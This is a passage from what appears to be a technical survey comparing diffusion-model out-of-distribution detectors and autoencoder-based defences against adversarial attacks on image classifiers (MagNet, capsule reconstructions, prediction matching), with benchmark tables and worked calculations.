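*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using each of four datasets as the normal data against the other three, with 500 normal and 500 OOD images per test. Besides DDPM-OOD and LMD, its table includes detectors that use other signals. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the model treats an image and its flipped or rotated copies consistently. DUO combines reconstruction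 error with a measure of sensitivity.

| Normal / OOD | DDPM-OOD | LMD | GEPC | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 88.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 61.8 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 94.4 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
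| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 64.2 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 42.7 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 49.6 | 59.5 | 56.3 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 87.0 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 78.0 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 97.2 | 74.9 | 87.2 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 99.6 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Average | 81.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 89.7 |

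DDPM-OOD does poorly on the near-OOD pair, scoring 61.8 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 46.2 the other way round. It also struggles to tell faces from CIFAR photographs, even though they look very different. The choice of normal data seems to matter at least as much as how similar the two datasets are. DDPM-OOD averages 96.2 when faces or house numbers are normal, but only 67.2 when CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is. A model that has learned to restore a hundred kinds of object can probably restore many other things too.

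EigenScore and DUO do much better on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Their scores there differ by 0.4 points, which is well within the sampling error for 500 images of each kind. On the reverse pair, none of the five scores above 66.

The figures for DDPM-OOD and LMD all come from researchers who proposed competing methods. They match those in the EigenScore paper exactly, and Shoushtari is an author of both papers, so the new table doesn't count as a second test. On the six pairs that Graham and colleagues also tested, DDPM-OOD averaged 94.0 in their tests and 91.0 in the new table.

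EigenScore's average has dropped from 86.9 in the original paper to 83.8. The lower average is fairer, because Shoushtari and colleagues had originally chosen the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation images that included OOD ones. With one setting for all pairs, they got an average of 83.4, and their result for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 70.0 to 44.8.

Two more results from Javid and colleagues suggest that the older methods may not work as well on new data. With ImageNet photographs as normal and house numbers as OOD, DDPM-OOD scored 20.8, so LPIPS did not prevent the reversal there. LMD scored 48.5 at telling human faces from animal faces, far below the 99.1 that Liu and colleagues reported for faces against ImageNet photographs. Animal faces are a harder test, and Javid and colleagues have a competing method, so the result would be more convincing from a group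 without one.

### Why unfamiliar images can be easier to denoise

Javid and colleagues explain the reversal with a short calculation. They consider the error after a single pass through the denoiser, not a full chain of steps. Let D_p be the best possible denoiser for normal images and D_q the best possible one for OOD images. Given a noisy image, each returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. The detector has only D_p. The difference between its mean squared errors on OOD and normal images is

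[error of D_q on OOD − error of D_p on normal] + average of ‖D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)‖²

where the last average is over noisy OOD images. The part in brackets is the denoisability gap, which is negative if OOD images are easier to clean up than normal ones. The other part, the mismatch, measures the cost of using the wrong denoiser and can't be negative.

Suppose D_p has an error of 10 on normal images and D_q has an error of 4 on OOD images. If using D_p instead of D_q on the OOD images adds 3, their error is 7. The denoisability gap is 4 − 10 = −6 and the mismatch is 3, so the total difference in error is −3, and the OOD images score as more normal than the normal images.

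To test this in practice, Javid and colleagues measured both parts using trained denoisers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against images of house numbers. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the negative denoisability gap. The two estimates summed to within 8.3% of the observed difference, so the trained networks behaved much like the ideal denoisers in the calculation.

This contradicts a claim in the EigenScore paper that a normal denoiser's error is larger on average for OOD images. The supporting inequality correctly shows that D_p's error on OOD images can't be lower than D_q's on the same images, and in the example these errors are 7 and 4. But detection requires D_p's error on OOD images to be higher than its error on in-distribution images, which is 10.

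### Two sheets and the plane between them

Javid and colleagues also construct a case where everything can be worked out exactly. Normal images lie on two parallel sheets, and OOD images lie on the plane halfway between them. The images vary in the same way along the sheets, so only the coordinate across the sheets matters. Let it be −1 or 1 for normal images and 0 for OOD images, and let the noise have a standard deviation of s. The best denoiser for normal images turns a noisy coordinate y into

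tanh(y / s²)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. With heavy noise (s = 2), the denoiser maps a noisy value of 1 to 0.24, because the value could easily have come from either sheet and the denoiser averages the two. With light noise (s = 0.5), it maps the same value to 0.999.

The table gives the mean squared error across the sheets. It also gives the uncertainty, which is the normal model's variance for the clean coordinate given the noisy coordinate.

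| Noise, s | Error, OOD | Error, normal | Uncertainty, OOD | Uncertainty, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

Under heavy noise, the denoiser pulls every image towards the middle, where the OOD images lie, so their error is less than a quarter of the normal images' error. A denoiser made for the OOD images would always return 0 and make no error across the sheets, so the denoisability gap is −0.80 and the mismatch is 0.17. Under light noise, the denoiser can distinguish the sheets, and the OOD images have the larger error, as expected.

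In both rows, the uncertainty is higher for OOD images than for in-distribution images, and Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every noise level in this model. Uncertainty is highest halfway between the sheets, where both sheets are equally plausible, and noisy OOD images land there more often. Under heavy noise, though, the difference is small, with 0.83 for OOD images and 0.80 for in-distribution images.

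The model places the OOD images midway between classes, where a normal denoiser is most uncertain. They resemble the blends of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found between those two classes of digit. But there is no obvious reason for images of house numbers to lie midway between kinds of photograph. Measurements on trained denoisers show that house numbers are easier to denoise, but they don't show that this geometry is the cause.

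### What sensitivity adds to the error

We can measure a denoiser's uncertainty by how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. In the two-sheet model with s = 2, changing a noisy value from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 0.025, a slope of 0.25. Multiplying this slope by the noise variance, 4, gives 1, the variance of a coordinate equally likely to be −1 or 1. The same relation holds for images, with a matrix of slopes instead of a single slope.

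DUO measures this reaction inside the network instead of at the output. It adds noise to the image, shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards in 32 random directions, and records how the activations of one intermediate layer change. From these changes it computes how much the layer responds along its three most sensitive directions, and adds up the three values. A larger sum counts as evidence that the image is OOD.

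The final score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the pixel error, each standardized on normal images. To choose the layer and the weight, DUO uses rotated and upside-down copies of normal images as stand-in anomalies. The weight on the error ranges from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. Here is what each part contributes on six of the twelve pairs, with the average over all twelve:

| Normal / OOD | Error alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
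|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 14.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 12.2 | 89.9 | 83.9 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 55.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 69.7 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.5 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 70.4 | 85.6 | 89.7 |

Pixel error fails badly when house numbers are the out-of-distribution images, but sensitivity detects them. When house numbers are the normal data, pixel error works better than sensitivity. DUO, which combines the two, usually comes close to the better one or beats it. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, however, DUO scores six points lower than sensitivity alone on house numbers and 15 points lower than pixel error alone on faces.

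The intermediate layer seems to matter. For house numbers, Javid and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the best intermediate layers rose clearly above its normal value, while the sensitivity of the output barely changed or fell. Choosing the layer is still a weak point for DUO, whose average rose from 89.7 to 92.0 when they used real OOD images from one other dataset to help choose its layer and noise levels.

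### Scores that leave out the error

EigenScore measures the uncertainty at the denoiser's output. It looks for the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain by nudging the noisy image, using the change in the output as the next nudge, and repeating. It then adds up the variances along the top three directions over several noise levels. Its results are weaker on images of house numbers, which fits the finding that the output's sensitivity is a weak signal for detecting them.

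Shoushtari and colleagues advise against heavy noise, and their tests support this, since going from five noise levels to ten lowered the average AUROC from 83.4 to 80.8. But the lemma they offer to explain this is wrong. It states that the variance in every direction approaches the noise variance as the noise grows, whereas the variance across the sheets in the two-sheet model never exceeds 1. Javid and colleagues show that, for mixtures of Gaussians, the uncertainty instead approaches the overall spread of the normal data. It is then the same for every image, so it can't separate normal images from the rest.

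GEPC relies on symmetry and doesn't need to reconstruct the image. A diffusion model implicitly estimates the score of a noisy image, which is the direction in which the image would become more probable. If mirrored images are as common as unmirrored ones in the training data, mirroring an image should mirror this direction. GEPC flips, rotates or shifts the noisy image, computes the new direction, undoes the transformation on it and measures how far the result is from the original direction.

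Rouzoumka and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Gaussian distribution. With mean 0 and variance 1, the score at 1 is −1. Flipping the sign of the input and then of the output gives −1 again, so the discrepancy is zero. With mean 2, the two values are 1 and −3, and the discrepancy is 4. But it is 4 at every other point too, so a detector built on this one model would give all images the same score. The example shows only that the measure detects an asymmetric distribution. The measure can detect unusual images only if the network behaves less symmetrically on them than on familiar ones. This is plausible, because training constrains the network only near normal images, but it has to be tested. GEPC was the best of the five on CIFAR-10 against faces, at 93.5, and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

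Another group of methods scores the path from the image to noise. DiffPath (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) adds noise to an image in a few steps and records the noise that the model predicts at each step and how that prediction changes between steps. With a single model trained on faces, its AUROC averaged 78.4 on the twelve pairs. It scored 99.3 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet but only 55.4 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The TinyImageNet score may be high because those images were resized.

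Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, apply the same idea to medical images, using five noising steps. They fit a distribution to the scores of normal images and flag any image whose score is improbably high or low. A reversed score therefore does less harm than it would with a one-sided threshold.

Abdi and colleagues' near-OOD tests hold out some classes of a dataset, such as diseased cases when the model has seen only healthy ones, and their far-OOD tests use other kinds of medical image. One version of their method reuses two models trained on a single large medical dataset, one for colour images and one for grey. It averaged 83.3 on the near-OOD tests and 93.7 on the far-OOD ones. A competing diffusion model that reconstructs each image scored 75.8 and 77.4, but Abdi and colleagues used their own reimplementation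 of it. Retraining their own model for each dataset gave 77.8 and 98.3, so much of the near-OOD advantage depended on the training data. A model trained on ImageNet photographs scored 45.6 on pneumonia, compared with 86.8 for the medical one.

Leaving out the reconstruction also means the method can't show doctors which part of an image is suspicious. It gives one score for the whole image, whereas a reconstruction can at least be compared with the original part by part.

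### Computing cost

A plain autoencoder needs one pass through the network per image. Diffusion detectors need many more, and the number varies enormously. Javid and colleagues timed six of them on a single Nvidia A100 processor, one image at a time:

| Method | Passes through the network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
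| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |

At these speeds, 10,000 images would take LMD about 22 days and DUO 47 minutes. Time depends on more than the number of passes, because some passes can run in parallel. DUO's 32 nudges are independent, for example, while each denoising step in a reconstruction can start only after the previous one finishes.

The 350 passes for DDPM-OOD are far fewer than the original design required. Reconstructing from 100 noise levels takes 50,500 passes if the model removes the noise one step at a time, and 5,050 with the faster procedure that Graham and colleagues used. They found that using 25 noise levels reduced this to 1,225 passes and lowered AUROC by an average of 0.58 points, while using 13 levels took 637 passes and lowered it by 1.49 points. They considered the method suitable for medical imaging, where a warning within minutes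 may be soon enough, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

Abdi and colleagues' medical method took 55 milliseconds per image on a faster processor, an Nvidia H100, compared with 940 for the reconstruction-based diffusion model they also tested.

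## Which attacks are caught when the attacker ignores the detector?

Reconstruction error often detects oblivious attacks that change an image a lot, but it misses many small changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, are therefore among the hardest to detect. Comparing the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction catches some attacks that reconstruction error misses.

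### Why the size of the change matters

An attack adds a change δ to an image x. Let A(x) = D(E(x)) be the reconstruction, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of A, the most it can stretch a distance. The attack changes the difference between image and reconstruction by δ − (A(x + δ) − A(x)). The first part has length ‖δ‖ and the second is at most L‖δ‖ long, so

|R(x + δ) − R(x)| ≤ (1 + L) ‖δ‖

A PGD attack limited to changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/256 can move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 2/256 × √3072 = 0.43. With a limit of 8/256, the maximum distance is 1.73.

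An autoencoder's ordinary error can easily exceed the size of either attack. The VAE that Yamaç and colleagues tested reconstructed sharp video frames at 27.59 dB, an error of about 0.042 per pixel value. At that rate, an image of CIFAR-10 size would have an error of 2.31. If the attack doesn't change the reconstruction, the whole change to the image ends up in the error. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a new error of √(2.31² + 0.43²) = 2.35 for the weaker attack and 2.89 for the stronger one. The weaker attack's rise of 0.04 would be too small to distinguish from the differences between normal images.

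A more accurate autoencoder doesn't necessarily help. One that copies every input also copies the attacker's change, and its error stays where it was.

Published results mostly fit this argument. The autoencoder that Osada and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 performed close to chance against the weaker PGD attack and somewhat better against the stronger one, although the flow model behind PRE detected both well. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet detected every FGSM image at ε = 32 but only 3% at ε = 16. These limits are presumably on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, they would allow changes of length 7.0 and 3.5 once pixels are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Detection probably rises so steeply because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the changes to different images are about equally long and the images'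 reconstruction errors cross the threshold at about the same ε.

### What MagNet checks

MagNet compares pixels, but it can also compare what the classifier makes of them. It runs the classifier on the image and on its reconstruction, which gives two lists of class probabilities, P and Q. The detector flags the image if the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is too large:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

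Reconstruction may remove enough of a small adversarial perturbation to change the classifier's prediction, even when the pixel error looks normal.

When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can be tiny even if the raw scores for the image and its reconstruction differ widely. Suppose a two-class classifier's raw score for the top class is 30 points above the other for the image, and 10 points above it for the reconstruction. Both top-class probabilities round to 1.000, and the divergence is about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before computing probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to 0.05.

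MagNet uses only the two pixel-error detectors for digits. For CIFAR-10, it combines one L1 error detector with two divergence detectors, at temperatures of 10 and 40. If no detector flags an image, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which may undo a small attack.

In the published results, an attacked image counts as a success if MagNet either flags it or labels it correctly, so the figures are not detection rates. The table also gives the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly without a defence.

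| Attack and norm | MNIST: limit | No defence | MagNet | CIFAR-10: limit | No defence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| BIM, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
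| BIM, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | – | 0.0% | 99.5% | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | – | 0.0% | 99.8% | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | – | 0.0% | 92.0% | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Several of MagNet's perfect scores on MNIST are weak evidence that it works. The classifier still labelled 96.8% of digits correctly under the weaker FGSM attack, so MagNet had to deal with only the remaining 3.2%. The Carlini-Wagner results are stronger evidence because that attack fooled the classifier every time. On unaltered images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

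MagNet's success depends on more than the Euclidean length of the change. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ limit of 0.010 allows a length of up to 0.55, close to the L2 limit of 0.50, yet MagNet dealt with 96.0% of the L∞ BIM images and 83.3% of the L2 ones. An L2 attack can concentrate its change in a few pixels.

Meng and Chen also varied the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The detectors caught high-confidence images, which usually carry larger changes, and the repair step corrected low-confidence ones. On CIFAR-10, performance dipped at intermediate settings, where the changes were too large to repair but too small to detect, though it stayed above 80%.

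The 99.9% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 3% that Liu and colleagues report for a larger ε. If both figures are right, MagNet must have repaired most of these images without detecting them. Differences between the implementations could also explain the gap.

### Attacks that change few pixels

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that an oblivious attacker can get past MagNet by penalizing the L1 norm of the change. They used the elastic-net attack, EAD, which minimizes

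c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β ‖x′ − x‖₁

Here x′ is the altered image, f is the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and c and β are weights. Setting β = 0 reduces EAD to the Carlini-Wagner attack. After each step, EAD sets any pixel change of β or less to zero and shrinks the others by β. With β = 0.05, a change of 0.03 disappears and one of 0.20 becomes 0.15. The attack drops changes that contribute little and keeps a few large ones.

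Lu and colleagues used the undefended classifier to attack 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, then passed the results to MagNet. On MNIST, up to 90% of the EAD images got through, compared with 10% of the Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80% and 52%.

The 52% is far worse than Meng and Chen's results, in which fewer than 20% of Carlini-Wagner images got through at any confidence. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original performance even with the published training settings, so they trained their own MagNet. Their comparison of the two attacks is still fair, since both faced the same defence. But each figure is the attack's best result over many confidence levels, and for EAD also over several values of β. An attacker who knew nothing about MagNet couldn't pick the best setting this way.

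Adding two divergence detectors to MagNet on MNIST cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoder alone, from 3 to 256 filters per layer, raised the rate to 94.3%, and making both changes gave 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, the wider autoencoder also raised EAD's success rate, to 93.7%. This may be because a wider network reproduces more detail, including the attacker's changes. Training the autoencoder on L1 error instead of squared error didn't stop EAD either.

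The successful EAD images also show that Euclidean (L2) length alone can be a misleading measure of a change's size. On CIFAR-10, EAD's most successful setting made changes with an average L2 norm of 0.81 and an average L1 norm of 2.9, compared with 0.13 and 3.7 for Carlini-Wagner. EAD's changes were much larger in L2 but slightly smaller in L1, so they would be slightly harder to detect by adding up absolute pixel differences.

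### Training the autoencoder to match predictions

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that training on pixel error is a mistake for this purpose. An autoencoder that learns to return its input as faithfully as possible has no reason to remove an adversarial change. They train the autoencoder on normal images to minimize

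KL(M(x) ‖ M(A(x)))

where M(x) is now the list of class probabilities from the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. No term rewards similar pixels, and the reconstructions can look like noise. What matters is that the classifier gives them the same label. The detection score is the same divergence.

Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that a normal image shows a cat and 85% sure that its reconstruction does, with the rest of the probability on one other class. The divergence between the two predictions is about 0.01. If an attack makes the classifier 90% sure that a picture of a dog shows a cat, but the classifier is only 20% sure that the reconstruction does, the divergence is 1.15.

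The tests included SLIDE, an L1-based attack that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. MagNet was less effective against this kind of attack. The attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoder. The AUROC for both Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE was 99.9 on MNIST and about 98.4 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier that was 93.2% accurate, the AUROC was 93.0 for Carlini-Wagner and 88.8 for SLIDE.

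Vacanti and Van Looveren compare prediction matching with pixel-error training only by accuracy after correction, when the classifier labels the reconstruction of a flagged image. On CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, this accuracy was 80.5% with prediction matching and 16.5% with pixel-error training. They don't report how well the same autoencoder detects attacks when trained on pixel error.

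The gap probably overstates the benefit. The pixel-trained version scored between 16.2% and 16.6% against every attack tested, regardless of strength. That suggests the classifier couldn't classify its reconstructions accurately even without an attack, which is plausible because the code has only 40 numbers for an image of 3,072 values. MagNet's autoencoder for photographs, which doesn't shrink the image, would have been a fairer comparison. With a weaker classifier, the gap was much smaller, at 75.5% against 60.2%.

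Prediction matching also changes which images the detector flags. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other damage, the average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times higher when the damage turned a correct label into a wrong one than when it left the label unchanged. An unfamiliar image that gets the same label before and after reconstruction can still pass.

### Rebuilding an image from its predicted class

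Another way to use the classifier is to check whether an image looks like its predicted label. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) starts from capsule networks, in which each class has its own group of units, called a capsule. Each capsule outputs a vector that describes how the particular image looks, rather than a single number for the class. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's vector, with all other classes' vectors set to zero. If an attack makes the classifier classify a 4 as a 1, the reconstruction tends to look like a 1, so the reconstruction error is large.

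This kind of detection only requires that the attacked image look unlike the class the classifier assigned to it, so it can work even when the image lies on the data manifold.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, compared three networks with equal numbers of parameters. The first was a capsule network that rebuilt the image from only the predicted class's capsule. The second was an ordinary convolutional network with its last hidden layer divided into one group of units per class, and it rebuilt the image from only the predicted class's group. The third used the whole layer. They set each network's threshold to flag 5% of normal validation images.

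The table gives the share of all attacked images that both fool the classifier and escape detection. The attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as fooling the classifier.

| Dataset | Attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, BIM and PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
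| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 29% | 33% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| SVHN | BIM | 70% | 90% | 92% |
| SVHN | PGD | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

The two convolutional networks differ only in whether the reconstruction depends on the predicted class. This dependence cuts the undetected share from 63% to 28% against Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, but it hardly helps on SVHN. The capsule network usually does best, though not against BIM and PGD on Fashion-MNIST.

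The perfect results on MNIST came from attacks that made very large changes to the images. The limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a change with a Euclidean length of 8.4, thirty times the length allowed in MagNet's FGSM test, where the limit was 0.010. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, but it keeps its changes small.

On SVHN, the limit of 0.1 still allows a length of 5.5, yet most attacks went undetected. The images contain colour, background and often parts of neighbouring digits, and the network has to rebuild all of this from a description of a single digit. Errors on normal images are therefore probably large and variable, which makes attacks harder to distinguish. Frosst and colleagues had already warned that pixel distance would work poorly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

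On SVHN, the capsule network barely distinguished Carlini-Wagner images from normal ones. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged 6% of the attacked images, compared with about 5% of normal images.

Targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label, were easier to catch than untargeted ones. On MNIST, only 2% of targeted Carlini-Wagner images escaped the capsule network. On SVHN, 68% of untargeted PGD images escaped, compared with 46% of targeted ones. Some of this difference is due to failed attacks, because targeted PGD produced the intended label on only 84% of the SVHN images.

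Qin and colleagues also tested digits with ordinary damage instead of attacks. The capsule network mislabelled 92% of digits with altered contrast but flagged all of those mistakes. It mislabelled 10.3% of blurred digits and failed to flag two fifths of those mistakes, which fits the tendency of smooth images to get low reconstruction errors.

### Looking inside the classifier

A tiny change to an image's pixels may become much larger inside the classifier. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* that each layer can enlarge distances, and that these enlargements multiply. If each of four stages doubles the distance between two images, a change of length 0.43 becomes 6.9. Ordinary differences between images grow too, but the attacker has picked a direction to which the classifier reacts strongly.

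The detector uses a separate autoencoder for the activations at the end of each main block of the classifier. Each autoencoder yields two numbers, its reconstruction error and the length of its latent code, called the latent norm. The latent norm is a simple latent penalty, because training pulls the codes of normal images towards a fixed distribution. An isolation forest, trained only on normal images, then combines the numbers from all layers. The forest splits the data at random until each point stands alone, and treats points that separate after only a few splits as outliers.

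The next table gives the AUROC of this one-class detector, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, for two classifier designs. The normal test images include copies with random noise added.

| Attack | DenseNet: error | DenseNet: norm | DenseNet: both | ResNet: error | ResNet: norm | ResNet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 76.1 | 90.9 | 97.7 | 77.1 | 97.2 |
| BIM | 94.7 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 90.2 |
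| PGD | 91.4 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepFool | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 81.6 | 56.0 | 79.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.7 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 58.6 | 79.1 |

Adding the norm to the error usually changes the result by two points or less, and with ResNet it slightly worsens detection of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The exception is PGD on ResNet, where the norm alone detects the attack better than the error does, and adding it to the error gains eight points. On ResNet, PGD is also about as hard to detect as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

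The norm does contain useful information. In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues trained a detector on examples of each attack, using 10% of the test images. Adding the norm raised the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner from 89.6 to 94.4, averaged over all six combinations of classifier and dataset. In the one-class test, it lowered the AUROC from 76.5 to 75.4. A detector needs examples of the attack to learn how to weigh the two numbers, and the one-class detector is trained only on normal images.

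FGSM images already stand out in the early layers, while DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images look normal until the last layers. Running PGD for more steps made it easier to detect, so the attack that most damages the classifier isn't always the hardest to detect.

For comparison, Wójcik and colleagues tested a detector by Roth and colleagues (2019) that uses no reconstruction and measures how the classifier's outputs change when noise is added. Its AUROC was between 94 and 99 for PGD but never above 77 for the other four attacks. A detector tested only on PGD can therefore look much better than it is.

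### Masked autoencoders and other recent detectors

*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) protects a brain tumour classifier with a masked autoencoder. In training, the autoencoder receives only a quarter of each image's patches and learns to fill in the rest. At test time, the detection score is the average reconstruction error over the patches. A diffusion model cleans the flagged images before classification. The tests used PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain scans.

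The detector ranks the images by error and flags the top 5% on CIFAR-10 and the top 18% on Br35H, rather than using a fixed error threshold. If none of 1,000 Br35H scans is attacked, it still flags 180. If 500 are attacked, it can catch at most 180 of them, or 36%.

Karami and colleagues report that 87.3% of attacked brain scans were labelled correctly, compared with 49.5% for an earlier defence, but they give no detection rate. If the ranking covered the attacked scans, the diffusion model cleaned only 18% of them, so at least 69% of all attacked scans must have been labelled correctly without cleaning. Most of the robustness would then come from the classifier, not the detector. The results for a different PGD attack on CIFAR-10 also need checking, because the accuracy is 69.1% in the text but 51.4% in the table.

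*AutoDetect* (2025) is meant to detect adversarial patches, which are visible stickers or patterns that disrupt object detectors. It divides the error map into equal squares and scores the image by the highest average error in any square. This suits local attacks. If a patch fills one square covering 1% of the image and has ten times the normal error, the average over the whole image rises by only 9%, but the error in that square rises tenfold.

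The method compares this maximum with the distribution over all squares from normal images, so the threshold has to be set at a percentile very close to 100. With 100 independent squares per image and a threshold at the 95th percentile, 99.4% of normal images would have at least one square above it.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) combines reconstruction error with a latent penalty to detect attacks on a classifier's intermediate features. The attacker generates false features by moving between codes in a VAE's latent space, so the features look normal. The detector also uses a VAE, and its latent penalty measures how far the code has shifted. Using a VAE is sensible against this attack, but it also favours the detector, because the attacker relies on the same kind of model.

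*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also compares predictions, but without an autoencoder. It slightly perturbs a medical image at test time and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes, which requires no extra training.

### Results by attack

The final table shows the main results. Only figures in the same column are comparable. "Stopped" means that MagNet flagged an attacked image or labelled it correctly. "Undetected" is the share that fooled the classifier and escaped the detector, so lower is better. The results from Lu and colleagues are for the attacker's best settings. The L1-based attack is EAD in their column and SLIDE in the prediction-matching column. The layer-wise figures use reconstruction error alone and are averaged over both classifiers and all three datasets.

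| Attack | MagNet, original, CIFAR-10: stopped | MagNet, retrained by Lu and colleagues, CIFAR-10: stopped | Prediction matching, CIFAR-10: AUROC | Capsule network, MNIST / SVHN: undetected | Layer-wise error: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9–100.0% | – | – | 0% / 67% | 94.9 |
| BIM | 76.3–99.9% | – | – | 0% / 70% | 91.8 |
| PGD | – | – | – | 0% / 68% | 80.4 |
| DeepFool | 93.4% | – | – | – | 75.9 |
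| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 93.7% | 48% | 93.0 | 19% / 94% | 76.5 |
| L1-based | – | 20% | 88.8 | – | – |

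## What if the attacker knows the reconstruction error is checked?

An attacker who knows about the check can usually evade it, though doing so requires a somewhat larger change to the image. The defences researchers have tested remain partly effective on handwritten digits but lose most of their effectiveness in nearly all tests on colour images.

### Wrong label, low error

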